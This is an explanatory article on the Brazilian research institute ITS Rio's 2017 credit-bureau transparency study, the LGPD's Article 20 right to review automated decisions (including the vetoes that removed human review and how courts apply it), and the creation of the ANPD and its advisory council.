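# ITS Rio on Brazil's data protection law (LGPD) and automated decision-making

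## Before the law: ITS Rio's 2017 study of credit bureaus

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro, or ITS Rio) is a Brazilian research institute that works on technology, law and society. Directories such as Koala date its founding to 2013. Columbia Global Centers' *ITS* describes it as a non-profit association on the think tank model, with professors and researchers from several universities. The World Economic Forum's profile *Ronaldo Lemos* lists Lemos, a lawyer, as its founder and chief scientific officer. The Forum also lists Fabro Steibel as executive director, and the Global Network Initiative lists Carlos Affonso Souza as co-founder and director. Besides research and teaching, ITS Rio campaigns for policies that protect privacy, freedom of expression and access to knowledge.

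Brazil's general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), is Law 13.709 of 14 August 2018. It governs how companies and public bodies may collect, use and share information about people, and what those people may demand of them. Its main model was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 20 of the LGPD covers solely automated decisions, which are decisions about a person made by processing data with no human taking part. For example, a shop's system might refuse a customer an instalment plan without any employee looking at the case.

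ITS Rio studied automated decisions before the LGPD existed. Its *Transparência e Governança nos algoritmos* ("Transparency and governance in algorithms") is a case study of credit bureaus, which collect data on people's finances and habits and sell risk assessments to lenders and shops. The English summary, *Algorithm Transparency and Governance*, is dated 25 May 2017. Both versions appeared under the institute's name, without individual authors. ITS Rio wanted to know how the bureaus' use of personal data affects vulnerable groups, and which practices would make the bureaus more open with the people whose data they hold.

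### How a credit score comes about

Brazilian credit bureaus grew out of shopkeepers' lists. Starting in Porto Alegre in 1951, local chambers of commerce pooled the names of customers who had not paid. National services (Serasa, Boa Vista and SPC Brasil) gradually replaced these local lists. Some bureaus have since moved into marketing, market research and trading the information itself.

A bureau begins scoring by gathering data, some from public sources, such as lawsuits and notaries' records of unpaid debts, and some from its own databases. ITS Rio adds that bureaus seek as much data as they can get, including facts with no direct bearing on a person's ability to repay, such as health or genetic data. It bases this claim on a World Bank guide to the industry in general. Its own tables of the data used by the two Brazilian bureaus list no health or genetic data.

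The bureau uses these data to estimate the probability that the person will fail to repay a debt, based on how people with similar characteristics behaved in the past. These characteristics may include age, gender, ethnicity or home postcode. The bureau then places the person in a risk class, which the lender, who is the bureau's customer, uses to decide whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate. Because the lender makes the decision, whether a refusal counts as solely automated depends on how the lender uses the bureau's assessment.

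A calculation with invented figures shows how the risk of default affects the interest rate. Suppose a lender makes a one-year loan, loses the whole sum if the borrower defaults, and has no other costs. If *p* is the probability of default and *r* the interest rate, the lender breaks even when (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1, or *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*). At the break-even rate, a borrower from a class with a 5% default rate pays about 5.3% interest, and one from a class with a 20% default rate pays 25%.

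Borrowers know their own finances, but without this kind of sorting, lenders cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones. If the two classes in the example are equally large, the average risk is 12.5% and the lender charges everybody about 14.3%. Safe borrowers then pay nearly three times what their own risk would justify, so some of them stay away. The average risk of those who remain goes up, and the lender has to raise the rate. Economists call this adverse selection. ITS Rio quotes a Bank of Canada article on how severe adverse selection can make a credit market collapse, and it accepts that bureaus benefit lenders and the economy by supplying the missing information.

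The argument against using risk classes is that they describe groups, and an individual loan applicant may not fit the description. ITS Rio borrows an example from the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in which a family's insurance premium rises when a teenager gets a driving licence, however carefully that teenager drives. People in the class get no chance to show that the generalisation does not fit them. The harm is greatest for what ITS Rio calls vulnerable groups, people who lack the same access to goods, services or civil rights as others, including the elderly, women, disabled people and the poor. Some American insurers refused life, health and disability cover to women who had suffered domestic violence, on the ground that they were more likely to claim. The insurers may well have been right statistically, but several states banned the practice. ITS Rio also considers Ashkenazi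 Jewish women, who more often carry a gene mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer. A lender who considered that risk could make mortgages unobtainable for the whole group, including the women without the mutation.

ITS Rio considers charging young drivers more for insurance a tolerable generalisation, but considers charging gay men more for health insurance because of HIV statistics a disproportionate one. Most readers will agree with both judgments, but ITS Rio gives no test for telling the two kinds of generalisation apart. In *Right to Informational Self-Determination in the Credit Market*, Colaço and Sampaio weigh a similar trade-off between cheaper, easier credit and people's control over their own data, and conclude that the two can coexist under certain conditions.

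The postcode is the hardest case for any such line. It is neutral in itself, but a bureau can combine it with statistics on who lives there to infer a good deal about a resident's likely income or background. Suppose two applicants have the same salary and the same clean payment record, but one lives where 5% of past borrowers defaulted and the other where 20% did. If the postcode alone set the price, the first would pay 5.3% and the second 25%, by the formula above. If most people in the second area belong to a vulnerable group, that group pays more for credit even though no file records who belongs to it, so deleting ethnicity from the database would not remove the difference.

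Real scoring models use many variables, so any one of them would have a smaller effect than this, and possibly none. ITS Rio presents the postcode effect as a possibility and does not claim to have found it at any bureau. It concludes that finding out whether a system discriminates requires examining its decision criteria as well as its input data. In a later doctoral thesis at the University of Brasília, Moura extends the argument to race and holds that automated credit scoring can reinforce Brazil's historical inequalities.

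### The law as it stood in 2017

Brazil had no general data protection law at the time, while about 110 other countries did, by ITS Rio's count. Several narrower laws governed credit bureaus, and two mattered most.

Under the older law, the Consumer Protection Code of 1990, a company could open a file on a consumer without consent but had to tell the consumer in writing. Consumers could see their files, have errors corrected, and sue if the company refused. Companies had to remove negative entries after five years.

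The other is Law 12.414 of 2011, on the positive credit register. Older registers listed defaults, while the positive register records payments people have made, so that they can build up a good credit history. As the law stood in 2017, before Congress amended it in 2019, a bureau needed a person's consent to open such a record. The information had to be objective, clear, true and easy to understand. The law barred "excessive" information, meaning anything unconnected with credit risk, and "sensitive" information, meaning social and ethnic origin, health, genetic data, sexual orientation, and political, religious and philosophical convictions. The list of sensitive information does not include age, sex or postcode, although ITS Rio counts the elderly and women among its vulnerable groups.

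The same law already contained a right to review, seven years before the LGPD. A person in the register could ask for a review of a decision made exclusively by automated means. The request went to the lender who had consulted the register, because the lender had made the decision. A neighbouring clause gave the person a right to know the main elements and criteria of the risk analysis, subject to business secrecy. ITS Rio lists the right to review among seven rights under the law but does not return to it when examining the bureaus. Knowing whether anybody had managed to use it between 2011 and 2017 would have been useful when Congress wrote a broader version.

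Most scoring happened outside the positive register. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for questions of federal statute, settled the legal status of scoring on 12 November 2014 in special appeal REsp 1.419.697, with Justice Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino as rapporteur. It held that credit scoring is a lawful commercial practice. Bureaus did not need consent for it because, in the court's view, a score is a statistical method for assessing risk, not a database. In 2015 the court summarized this in *Súmula 550*, a one-sentence statement of settled case law. The STJ (2024) kept the distinction, noting that the precedent concerns scoring specifically and that databases of payment histories come under the 2011 law.

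The ruling also set limits on credit scoring. Consumers may ask which personal information went into their score and where it came from. The court extended the 2011 bans on sensitive and excessive information to scoring. It gave colour, sexual orientation and religion as examples of sensitive information, and personal tastes and the football club one supports as examples of excessive information. The STJ held that the scoring company, the database manager, the source of the data and the lender can be jointly liable, without proof of fault, if a bureau uses such information or a lender wrongly refuses credit because of incorrect or outdated data. Consumers have no such claim over a low score based on accurate and permitted data. Súmula 550 entitles them only to clarifications and does not mention having a decision reviewed.

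ITS Rio saw a larger gap. The judges had approved statistical techniques for telling good loans from bad ones, but had not considered products, by then on sale, that sort everyone in society into segments.

### What the bureaus' own documents revealed

ITS Rio's main case was Mosaic, a Serasa Experian service that sorts people into ready-made socio-economic categories. The study also covered Data Plus, a Boa Vista service, for comparison. ITS Rio chose the two companies because they were the largest bureaus in Brazil and the only members of the national association of credit bureaus. It left out SPC Brasil, the third national service, because of that company's ties to the shopkeepers' chambers.

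The researchers had no access to either company's systems, so they read terms of use and product pages. They also used credit bureaus' contracts with public bodies, which Brazil's access to information law requires those bodies to publish. For both services, ITS Rio asked where the data come from, whether the person consented, whether the product identifies individuals, whether its categories are discriminatory, and whether people can find out what the bureau does with their data.

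The answers about sources were poor. Mosaic's data came almost entirely from third parties, which Serasa Experian described only as "varied sources" on consumers, companies and households. The company's contracts with customers disclaimed any duty to say more. ITS Rio considered this the most harmful omission. Under what data protection lawyers call the purpose principle, data collected for one purpose should not be used for an incompatible one, and nobody can check whether this principle was followed without knowing where the data came from.

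Boa Vista's list of data included the social identification number, which the state assigns to people due to benefit from social programmes. A federal decree allows the data that identify families in the government's register for those programmes to be used only for public policy and research. ITS Rio thought a bureau needs the person's authorisation to use the number, even where the state has published it for transparency. The list also included lifestyle and social class, which ITS Rio thought might well be "excessive" under the 2014 ruling.

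Mosaic normally returned a category for a person and no individual data. But Serasa Experian also sold lists of named people who matched a chosen category, and its documents did not make clear which data came with the names. ITS Rio found some category titles questionable because they invited exclusion or played on cultural traits associated with marginalised people, and pictures of a typical member reinforced the effect. This is the study's most direct evidence on discrimination, since the researchers could see the titles and pictures. However, it covers only how Serasa Experian presented the categories to its customers, not how lenders used them.

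Some of the other data raise the postcode problem again. Mosaic used records of lost and stolen documents. There may be sound statistical reasons for this, but people who live in dangerous areas have documents stolen more often, and could get a worse assessment because they were robbed.

Neither bureau had a channel for people to learn how it used their data for these products. Both let people check whether they were on a default list, but ITS Rio pointed out that the STJ's ruling required more. The researchers based this finding on what the companies published. They do not report asking either bureau for the clarifications that Súmula 550 guarantees, which would have been a stricter test.

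The study is uneven in places. Many of the entries for Boa Vista read only "same as Mosaic". An annex labels each item of data as public or private, based on what the person concerned would expect rather than on strict legality, and it classes the home address, including the postcode, as private. The comments in one of the annex's tables seem to belong to a different table. For instance, a note on records of credit enquiries says they are available from the national statistics institute. It is therefore better not to rely on the labels in that table.

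The study had no access to the scoring models and relied on sources such as contracts and product pages. These can establish what a company says it collects, what it sells and what it tells the public. They cannot show which variables a model uses, how much weight each one has, how often the predictions are wrong, or whether people from one group get worse scores than people from another with the same payment record. ITS Rio concedes much of this, writing that a full analysis of risk would need information on the bureaus' procedures that was not available, especially because combined data can reveal things that no single item does. The study therefore supports a firm conclusion about secrecy and a much weaker one about discrimination, since it shows that the bureaus had the means to discriminate but not whether discrimination occurred. Outsiders' access had not obviously improved five years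 later, when Lemos (2022), a master's dissertation on transparency in automated scoring, again used Serasa Experian as its example and again relied on privacy policies.

ITS Rio thought that publishing the algorithms would not have solved the problem. Companies claim trade secrecy, and even full disclosure would mean little to most people, because the systems are complex and those that learn from data can produce results their programmers did not foresee. ITS Rio considered other remedies, including a regulator for algorithms, and settled for the time being on controlling the data that go into the systems.

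The 2017 study recommends that credit bureaus record a source for every item of data, publish a clear account of the main parameters of their analysis and its possible effects on people, and set up an ombudsman's office where people can see and correct the data held on them. Bureaus that invoke trade secrecy should still find other ways to explain their systems. Bureaus should also use as little personal data as the purpose allows and anonymise what they pass on where possible. Even when they have obtained data legitimately, they should not process it in ways that reveal sensitive facts by inference or lead to discrimination. This last recommendation goes further than the 2011 law's list of banned data, because it covers information a bureau infers as well as information it records.

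All of this was voluntary, and Brazil had no data protection authority to push for it. ITS Rio admitted that its reading of the scattered statutes would not be obvious to bureaus, the public or even lawyers. It called for a general data protection law along the lines of Bill 5.276 of 2016, then before the Chamber of Deputies. The LGPD followed in August 2018, a little under fifteen months after the study.

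## The right to review automated decisions, 2018 to the present

With the LGPD, Congress extended the right to review from the positive credit register to every sector. Since the law came into force in September 2020, people have been able to use the right against banks, employers whose software screens CVs, and ride-hailing companies whose software shuts down drivers' accounts. The right is weaker than the version Congress first passed, because a provisional measure and then a presidential veto removed the guarantee that a human would conduct the review.

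### What Article 20 provides

In the English version on lgpd-brazil.info's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*, the main clause lets data subjects request a review of decisions that are made "solely on the basis of automated processing" and affect their interests. Its examples are decisions that define a person's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. A data subject is the human being whom the data describe, so a small firm that a bank turns down has no claim of its own, though its owner may have one if the bank assessed the owner's data.

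Under paragraph 1, the controller (the company or public body that decides how and why personal data are used) must, on request, give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. The controller may withhold commercial and industrial secrets, but paragraph 2 then allows the national data protection authority, the ANPD, to audit the processing for discrimination. The ANPD still has this power under the law, although industry's 2019 legislative agenda recommended removing it to protect trade secrets, according to the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, 2019).

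Article 20 does not define "solely", set a deadline for the review or explain how to tell whether a claim of secrecy is genuine. ANPD (2025) treats regulating the article as a legal duty and has consulted the public on it.

### One refused loan

*Existe um direito à explicação na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (Monteiro, 2018) begins with a customer who asks a bank to finance a first flat. The manager enters the customer's taxpayer number, the price, the deposit and the term. The system returns an interest rate so far above the advertised one that the purchase becomes impossible, although the customer has no debts and earns enough. The manager cannot explain the rate or change it. If the system had refused the loan outright, the customer might have turned to Article 20 of the LGPD to request a review.

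The customer must first show that the decision was solely automated. Monteiro counts a decision as fully automated even if a person carries out, communicates or checks it, so the manager's presence would not block the request. But the bank might answer that a credit officer had approved the refusal. The LGPD has no test for how much thought the officer must have given the refusal, and the customer cannot see how the bank made the decision. A bank could try to avoid Article 20 by adding an employee who nearly always agrees with the software.

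A customer can much more easily show that a refused mortgage affects their interests, but finding the right company to ask for a review may be harder. Although the bank made the decision, if it relied on a credit bureau's score, it may know little about how the bureau calculated that score. The main clause expressly includes decisions that define a credit profile, so the customer can argue that the score is itself a reviewable decision and write to the bureau as well.

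The customer can next ask the bank for information about the decision. A useful reply would be that the instalment exceeded a set share of the customer's income, or that a particular database showed two late payments. The bank may instead claim secrecy. Monteiro notes that the law has no criteria for when such a claim is justified, so somebody has to judge each case separately. The customer can then take the matter to the ANPD, which "may" carry out an audit under paragraph 2 but does not have to, and can audit only for discrimination. An audit might find that the model treats all groups alike without revealing that the refusal rested on a typing error. Paragraph 2 allows an audit only if the bank has claimed secrecy, so a vague reply that doesn't mention it is not enough, although the customer could still complain to the ANPD or sue.

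The bank may leave the review itself to software. If it runs the same model on the same data, it gets the same result. The result can change if the bank corrects the data or alters the model, or if somebody considers facts, such as a new job, that a rerun would miss because the model leaves them out. Even a human reviewer may confirm the refusal, because Article 20 guarantees a review but not a different outcome.

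### How the human reviewer left the law

The law of August 2018 gave people a right to request review "por pessoa natural", by a natural person. In December 2018 President Michel Temer deleted those words through Provisional Measure 869, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. When Congress converted the measure into Law 13.853 of 2019, which also founded the ANPD, it restored human review in a new paragraph 3. That paragraph left the details to the ANPD, which was to consider the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its data processing. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019.

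Melo and Roncatto (2021), in *Direito à explicação das decisões automatizadas*, reproduce the president's reasons for the veto. He argued that allowing human review of every solely automated decision was against the public interest because it would make the business plans of many companies, especially startups, unworkable. He also argued that it would interfere with credit risk analysis and new financial business models, reducing the volume of credit and affecting its price, with consequences for inflation and monetary policy. Melo and Roncatto write that the provisional measure kept human review, which is inconsistent with the change in the main clause.

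The strength of this argument depends on how many people would request a review, which the published reasons do not estimate. If a lender makes 100,000 automated decisions a month and each human review takes 20 minutes, requests from one applicant in 200 would require about 167 hours of work a month, or roughly one full-time employee. Requests from one in five would require about forty employees. Needing forty reviewers would hurt a startup, but needing one would not, and Congress's paragraph let the authority set lighter rules for small organisations. Extending the argument from this workload to inflation and monetary policy looks hard to defend.

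Melo and Roncatto collect several objections from Brazilian legal scholars. Ana Frazão and Carlos Goettenauer argue that a machine reviewing a machine amounts to a second algorithmic decision, with no real place for the reasons and guarantees people expect. Micaela Fernandes and Camila Oliveira see a risk of an endless loop in which each automated review leads to a request for another. Filipe Medon questions whether companies save money by doing without human reviewers, since they may later pay more in damages and lawyers' fees.

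Laura Schertel Mendes and Bruno Bioni go further, arguing that the LGPD's principles still require a person at some stage of a challenge, even if not at the first request. Melo and Roncatto agree that a person should do the review, and the comparative study *O Direito à Explicação nas Decisões Automatizadas* calls it unreasonable to exclude people from it. The difficulty with this reading is that the statute once contained the requirement, and the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. A judge who requires human review in every case is therefore enforcing a vetoed rule. It is easier to defend the narrower reading that Article 20 does not forbid human review, and that a judge may find that a particular automated review had too little substance to count as one.

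### Barred in Europe, allowed in Brazil

Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, said that the human reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds.

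In Brazil, a company needs no special exception to make decisions by software alone. It needs a legal basis for using the data, as it does for any processing, and Article 20 gives the person a remedy after the decision. The Brazilian threshold is also lower, because the decision need only affect the person's interests.

A European bank could also let software refuse the mortgage, since Monteiro gives automated credit risk assessment as an example of the contract exception. But the European customer can insist that a person reconsider the refusal, while the Brazilian customer has no express right to that. Monteiro concluded in 2018 that the Brazilian protections were substantially broader than the European ones, partly because they applied whether or not the processing rested on consent or a contract. That conclusion was reasonable when the text included human review. After the veto, it still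 holds for the range of decisions covered but not for the strength of the remedy.

Melo and Roncatto think the law's permissive starting point helps to explain the veto. A duty of human review is less burdensome where solely automated decisions are exceptional than where any company may make them. But the permissive rule also exposes more Brazilians to such decisions, which is a reason to require human review.

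### A right to explanation?

Carlos Affonso Souza, a director of ITS Rio, compared the two laws in a 2020 chapter with Christian Perrone and Eduardo Magrani. The chapter is a scholarly work, not an institute document. Melo and Roncatto cite it about a dozen times, without page numbers, and their citations give a fair idea of its positions but little of its reasoning.

In their chapter, Souza, Perrone and Magrani treat transparency as the guiding principle of the whole LGPD, one that obliges controllers to provide information even when nobody has asked for it. They see explanation as a compromise between economic and social interests. Companies may automate their decisions but must reduce the gap between what they know and what the people affected know. They do not ask companies to reveal technical details, so trade secrets stay protected, but a controller must show in ordinary language why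 it believes the automated decision best serves its aims.

This is close to ITS Rio's position in the 2017 credit bureau study, that bureaus that plead secrecy should find other ways to explain themselves. As a standard for individual cases, it may require too little. A bank could explain that it uses its model because the model reduces defaults, but the customer wants to know which facts led to the refusal and whether they are correct. The chapter may address this, but the points cited from it do not.

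The three authors also see review as useful to companies, because it lets them check their systems for hidden prejudice and improve them. They consider human review at least a recommended practice and expect it to increase users' trust. Their position is more cautious than that of Mendes and Bioni, who hold that the law still requires human involvement at some stage. No ITS Rio statement on the veto is easy to find, so the three scholars' view cannot be taken as the institute's.

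The chapter also looks at how European countries applied Article 22. Germany made an exception for insurance. The United Kingdom, then still bound by EU law, set out a procedure in which the company notifies the person, the person makes a request, and the company reports what it did and the result. France restricted automated decisions in the courts and in administrative appeals. The British procedure is the most interesting for Brazil, because Article 20 gives people a right to request a review but includes almost no rules for what happens after the request.

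Monteiro argues more fully that the LGPD contains a right to explanation. Article 6 establishes transparency as a principle. Article 19 entitles people to a statement, within 15 days, of where their data came from, the criteria used and the purpose. Paragraph 1 of Article 20 also entitles them to the criteria and procedures used in an automated decision. Monteiro also relies on Article 12, under which anonymised data can count as personal data when a company uses them to profile an identified person. The law could therefore cover the kind of postcode statistics that worried ITS Rio in 2017.

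Monteiro also finds support in the case law on credit scoring. The STJ had held that consumers may sue to learn the main elements of their risk analysis, subject to business secrecy, if those criteria affected them when they sought credit. Monteiro proposes applying the same rule under the LGPD, which would help a customer who was refused a mortgage but not someone who was merely curious about a score.

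The best-known doubts about a right to explanation concern the GDPR. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it contains no such right. In their view, it guaranteed only general information about how a system works, given before a decision, and not an explanation of a particular decision afterward. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved is a right to explanation, whatever it is called, and that the information must be good enough for people to use their other rights.

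In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an automated credit check, that people can require the controller to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. A controller that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to a court or authority, which weighs the competing interests.

Article 20 does not contain the word "explanation" either, but the European objection is much weaker against it. Paragraph 1 refers to criteria and procedures "used for the automated decision", which a person may request at any time, including after the decision. Silva and Cruz, like many Brazilian writers, call paragraph 1 the right to explanation. The wording does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. Arguably, either a list of the factors in a credit model or a statement of which factors counted against a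 particular customer would satisfy it, but only the second would help the customer contest a refusal.

Joshua Kroll and Solon Barocas, whom Melo and Roncatto cite, warn that full disclosure of how a system works lets people adjust their behaviour to get the result they want. Credit applicants might start paying their bills on time, which is harmless, but they might also give a relative's address in a better area. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that explanations do much good, and suggest that rights to transparency may be overrated, or even irrelevant, as a way to hold companies to account. The refused mortgage partly supports their view, since the customer might receive an excellent explanation and still not get the loan.

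### Article 20 in court

The best evidence on how judges use the article comes from *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (Silva, Costa and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the research centre CEDIS-IDP and the legal database company Jusbrasil. The researchers collected 24,634 documents published between October 2024 and October 2025 and kept 5,555 judgments that cite a provision of the LGPD and discuss data protection in substance. AI tools did much of the sorting, and a manual check of 300 decisions found that they had classified relevance and identified the articles correctly about 94% of the time.

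The right to review appears in 230 of the 5,555 judgments, or about 4%. It is still the most frequently cited of the data subject's rights, ahead of correction (144) and access to data (121). State courts handled 65% of the review cases and labour courts 34%. The survey does not count how many claimants won, and it cannot show how many people asked a company for a review and either got one or gave up without going to court.

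Many of the disputes concern drivers and couriers whose accounts a platform has blocked. The leading precedent is an STJ ruling of 18 June 2024, REsp 2.135.783, with Justice Nancy Andrighi as rapporteur. According to Silva and colleagues, the STJ held that the information a platform uses to remove a driver is personal data, so the LGPD applies. A platform may suspend a driver without warning if there is a risk to users or the platform. Afterwards, it must give the driver its reasons and a chance to respond, including the possibility of a review.

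Lower courts have continued to disagree. Some treat an automated block with no chance of defence or human review as unlawful, order the platform to restore the account and award damages. These judges give weight to human review despite the veto. Others reject claims for compensation because the worker cannot prove that they asked the platform for a review before suing. Under that approach, a driver can lose for not requesting a review, even if they received no reasons and saw no way to appeal. Claimants do not have to complain to the ANPD before suing, but they would be wise to send the company a written request for review and keep a copy.

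In the labour courts, Article 20 is usually secondary. Drivers and couriers are mostly trying to prove that they are employees, which the article does not decide. Judges use it to assess whether the platform removed them lawfully and how much compensation it owes.

Credit scoring accounts for 94 of the 230 judgments. In these cases, Silva and colleagues find that judges often cite Article 20 but base their decisions on other rights, such as access, correction or deletion. This may help a claimant whose file contains a mistake, but it does little for someone whose data are accurate and who objects to how the model used them, the problem ITS Rio raised in 2017.

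One case in the survey resembles the refused mortgage. A woman had a confirmed online reservation for a hire car, but the company turned her away at the counter, citing "internal data analysis". When she asked for the reasons, it told her that the LGPD prevented it from disclosing them. The judge concluded that the refusal came from automated processing and ruled in her favour, holding that companies cannot invoke the data protection law against the people it protects.

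## The creation of the data protection authority, from 2018

The woman who could not collect her hire car won in court, but the judgment binds only the company she sued. The next person rejected by an automated system has to find a lawyer and argue again about what a "solely" automated decision is. A regulator can define the term once for every company and set the review deadline that Article 20 lacks. It can also demand records that customers never see, and fine a company that ignores large numbers of requests that are each too small to justify a lawsuit.

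In Brazil, the ANPD does this work. Deputy Orlando Silva (2019), in *Parecer (CN) nº 1, de 2019*, a report to Congress on the measure that created the authority, lists its powers, which include making rules, interpreting the law, requesting information from any controller, taking complaints and punishing breaches. Only the ANPD may impose the LGPD's own penalties, including fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infringement. Ministries are also controllers, so the authority must be able to act against the government that funds it.

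ITS Rio's 2017 study had called for a general law like Bill 5.276. That bill listed the powers of a supervisory body without naming the body that would hold them, according to *Participação social e proteção de dados* (Avelino, Fonseca and Pompeu, 2023), a study for the government research institute Ipea. ITS Rio's support for the bill therefore doesn't show what kind of authority it wanted. There is no readily traceable statement from the institute or its directors, Ronaldo Lemos, Carlos Affonso Souza, Sérgio Branco and Fabro Steibel, on the 2018 veto, the link to the Presidency or the long delay, though they may well have commented at the time. The objections below came from other organisations. ITS Rio's documented involvement began in 2021, with the council that advises the ANPD.

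### A regulator inside the Presidency

Congress designed the ANPD as an *autarquia*, a public body with its own legal personality, budget and staff, attached to the Ministry of Justice. When President Temer signed the LGPD on 14 August 2018, he vetoed the authority and its council, objecting that only the president may propose new bodies in the executive branch. Parentoni's *Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* also gives two financial grounds: members of Congress may not add spending to a bill that comes from the executive, and the law restricts new spending in the last months of a presidential term. None of these grounds was an argument against having an independent regulator.

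Activists and businesses both objected. Bia Barbosa, of the media rights collective Intervozes, complained in Global Voices' *Will Brazil's forthcoming data protection law actually protect peoples' privacy rights?* (2018) that the veto left no guarantee that anyone would apply the law. Her coalition of digital rights groups, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, spent weeks asking party leaders to overturn it. Congresso em Foco's *Autoridade de proteção de dados está nas mãos do Congresso* (2018) reported that both houses had passed the original text unanimously, and that the groups feared any replacement would be less independent. Brasscom, an association of technology companies, also wanted an independent authority. According to notes published by NIC.br, which manages Brazil's internet domain names, Brasscom argued that such a body would help the country compete as well as protect privacy.

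In the last days of his term, Temer created the ANPD by Provisional Measure 869, as an organ of the Presidency. The government justified this design in an explanatory statement, *EM nº 00239/2018 MP* (2018), which Orlando Silva summarises. According to his summary, the authority would cost nothing extra because it would take over posts that already existed elsewhere in government. The matter was urgent because the veto had left nobody in charge of enforcement and the authority had to be running when the law took effect. It would still have technical autonomy because directors would serve fixed terms and could lose their posts only through resignation, a final court judgment against them or disciplinary proceedings.

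The matter was urgent. The president had to draft the text because of the rule about who may propose a new body, but that does not explain why the regulator belonged in his own office. The limit on end-of-term spending stopped mattering once Temer left. Cost remains a fair reason for starting small. But the protection for directors was weaker than it sounds. The president's chief of staff opened any disciplinary case, and the president could suspend the director while it ran and then decided the outcome. A director who investigated a ministry would have depended on the president, that ministry's superior, for money, staff and possibly the job.

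The measure also weakened the ANPD's oversight of the state. It removed the authority's power to issue opinions on the use of personal data for public security, and public bodies no longer had to notify it when they passed personal data to companies. Congress restored both provisions when it converted the measure into law in 2019. It also required Senate approval for directors, gave the ANPD decision-making as well as technical autonomy, and designated the arrangement as transitional, with a review within two years.

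President Bolsonaro signed Presidência da República's *Lei nº 13.853, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) with vetoes of his own. Besides human review, he struck out the authority's right to charge fees for its services and its power to suspend or ban a company's data processing. Congress later restored the sanctions but not the fees. According to Mayer Brown (2019), a law firm, he vetoed the fees on the grounds that a transitional organ of the central administration should not charge for services and should rely on its own resources. This reasoning is circular, because the government had put the ANPD where it had no separate budget and then used that position to justify denying it an income.

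Bruna Santos, of the digital rights organisation Coding Rights, welcomed the law on the whole when she spoke to Brasil de Fato in July 2019. People could now take a complaint to the ANPD if a company failed to resolve it. But she thought the authority would be hampered because it could make its own decisions but did not control its own money or organisation.

Parentoni collects these criticisms but defends the authority. He concedes that the design was not ideal, but argues that it was the only one possible at the time and that how a regulator uses its powers matters at least as much as its place in government. He cites Uruguay, whose data protection unit is also part of the government, inside the agency for electronic administration. In 2017 that unit issued 122 resolutions, audited more than 150 databases, 30 of them public, and imposed 17 fines and 8 warnings. So a regulator inside the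 executive can work, and can inspect the state. However, Parentoni's figures do not show how many of the fines were imposed on public bodies, which was the critics' concern.

### Sixteen months without directors

The law providing for the authority (ANPD) dates from July 2019, but Bolsonaro did not approve the ANPD's structure until August 2020. He did so in Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 10.474, de 26 de agosto de 2020* (2020), which was to take effect only when he had appointed the ANPD's president. The Senate questioned the nominees on 20 October, and the appointments were published on 6 November, sixteen months after the law. By then the LGPD had been in force for about seven weeks, during which people could request a review of an automated decision but had no data protection authority to complain to.

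The president of the new authority, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior, had been running the state telecommunications company Telebras (Palhares and Guedes, 2020, *Directors are appointed to Brazil's National Data Protection Authority*). Another director, Arthur Pereira Sabbat, came from the information security department of the Presidency's security office. Neither background proves a lack of independence, but the appointments offered little reassurance to people who already feared the authority's link to the Presidency.

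The ANPD began with 36 posts. One of its representatives told a Senado Federal hearing that it later received more, left over from the federal intervention in Rio de Janeiro, but still had far too few. The representative compared Brazil with the United Kingdom, where the authority had over 900 staff for about 70 million people. That is one employee for every 78,000 inhabitants, while Brazil started with one post for every 5.8 million. The comparison overstates the gap because the British office also handles freedom of information, but the gap is still large.

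### ITS Rio and the national council

The National Council for the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy (CNPD) advises the ANPD. It proposes guidelines for a national policy, suggests actions and holds debates, but it cannot overrule the authority. Thirteen of its 23 members come from outside government: civil society groups, research institutions, employers' confederations, other business associations and labour organisations.

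ITS Rio nominated one of its own people, Steibel, for the first council, where 28 candidates competed for three civil society seats. The ANPD shortlisted three names for each seat, and the president of the Republic made the final choice. In a vote of 30 April 2021, *Voto nº 3/2021/ANPD/JR/DIR/ANPD/PROTOCOLO/PR*, the ANPD director Rael (2021) placed Steibel on a shortlist with candidates from the Brazilian Bar Association and the consumer institute Idec, and asked colleagues to decide quickly because further delay could harm the authority's work. The Bar's candidate, Rodrigo Badaró, got the seat, and Steibel became the alternate, who attends when the full member is absent. Avelino and colleagues stress that seats belong to individuals, not to the organisations that nominate them.

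The selection was more open than critics had feared. The ANPD published the candidates' CVs, and its shortlists included organisations that opposed the government at the time. The balance of interests is easier to criticise, because business had five seats and labour only two. One of the labour seats went to a lawyer whose nominators included associations of machinery manufacturers, pharmacy chains and retailers.

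ITS Rio nominated Chiara de Teffé for the second council. Leitão (2023), in *Voto nº 18/2023/DIR/NR/ANPD*, put her on the shortlist in July 2023, shortly before the first members' terms ended on 8 August. President Lula did not appoint the new council until 25 June 2024, and the membership list in CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2024-2025* (2025) includes nobody from ITS Rio.

The second council's working groups met about sixty times and gave the ANPD over 800 pages of material for a national policy. Automated decisions were not among the council's main concerns. Members suggested AI and data protection as one of twelve themes, but the council set up no working group on it, and its six recommended priorities for the ANPD's 2025–2026 agenda did not include regulating Article 20.

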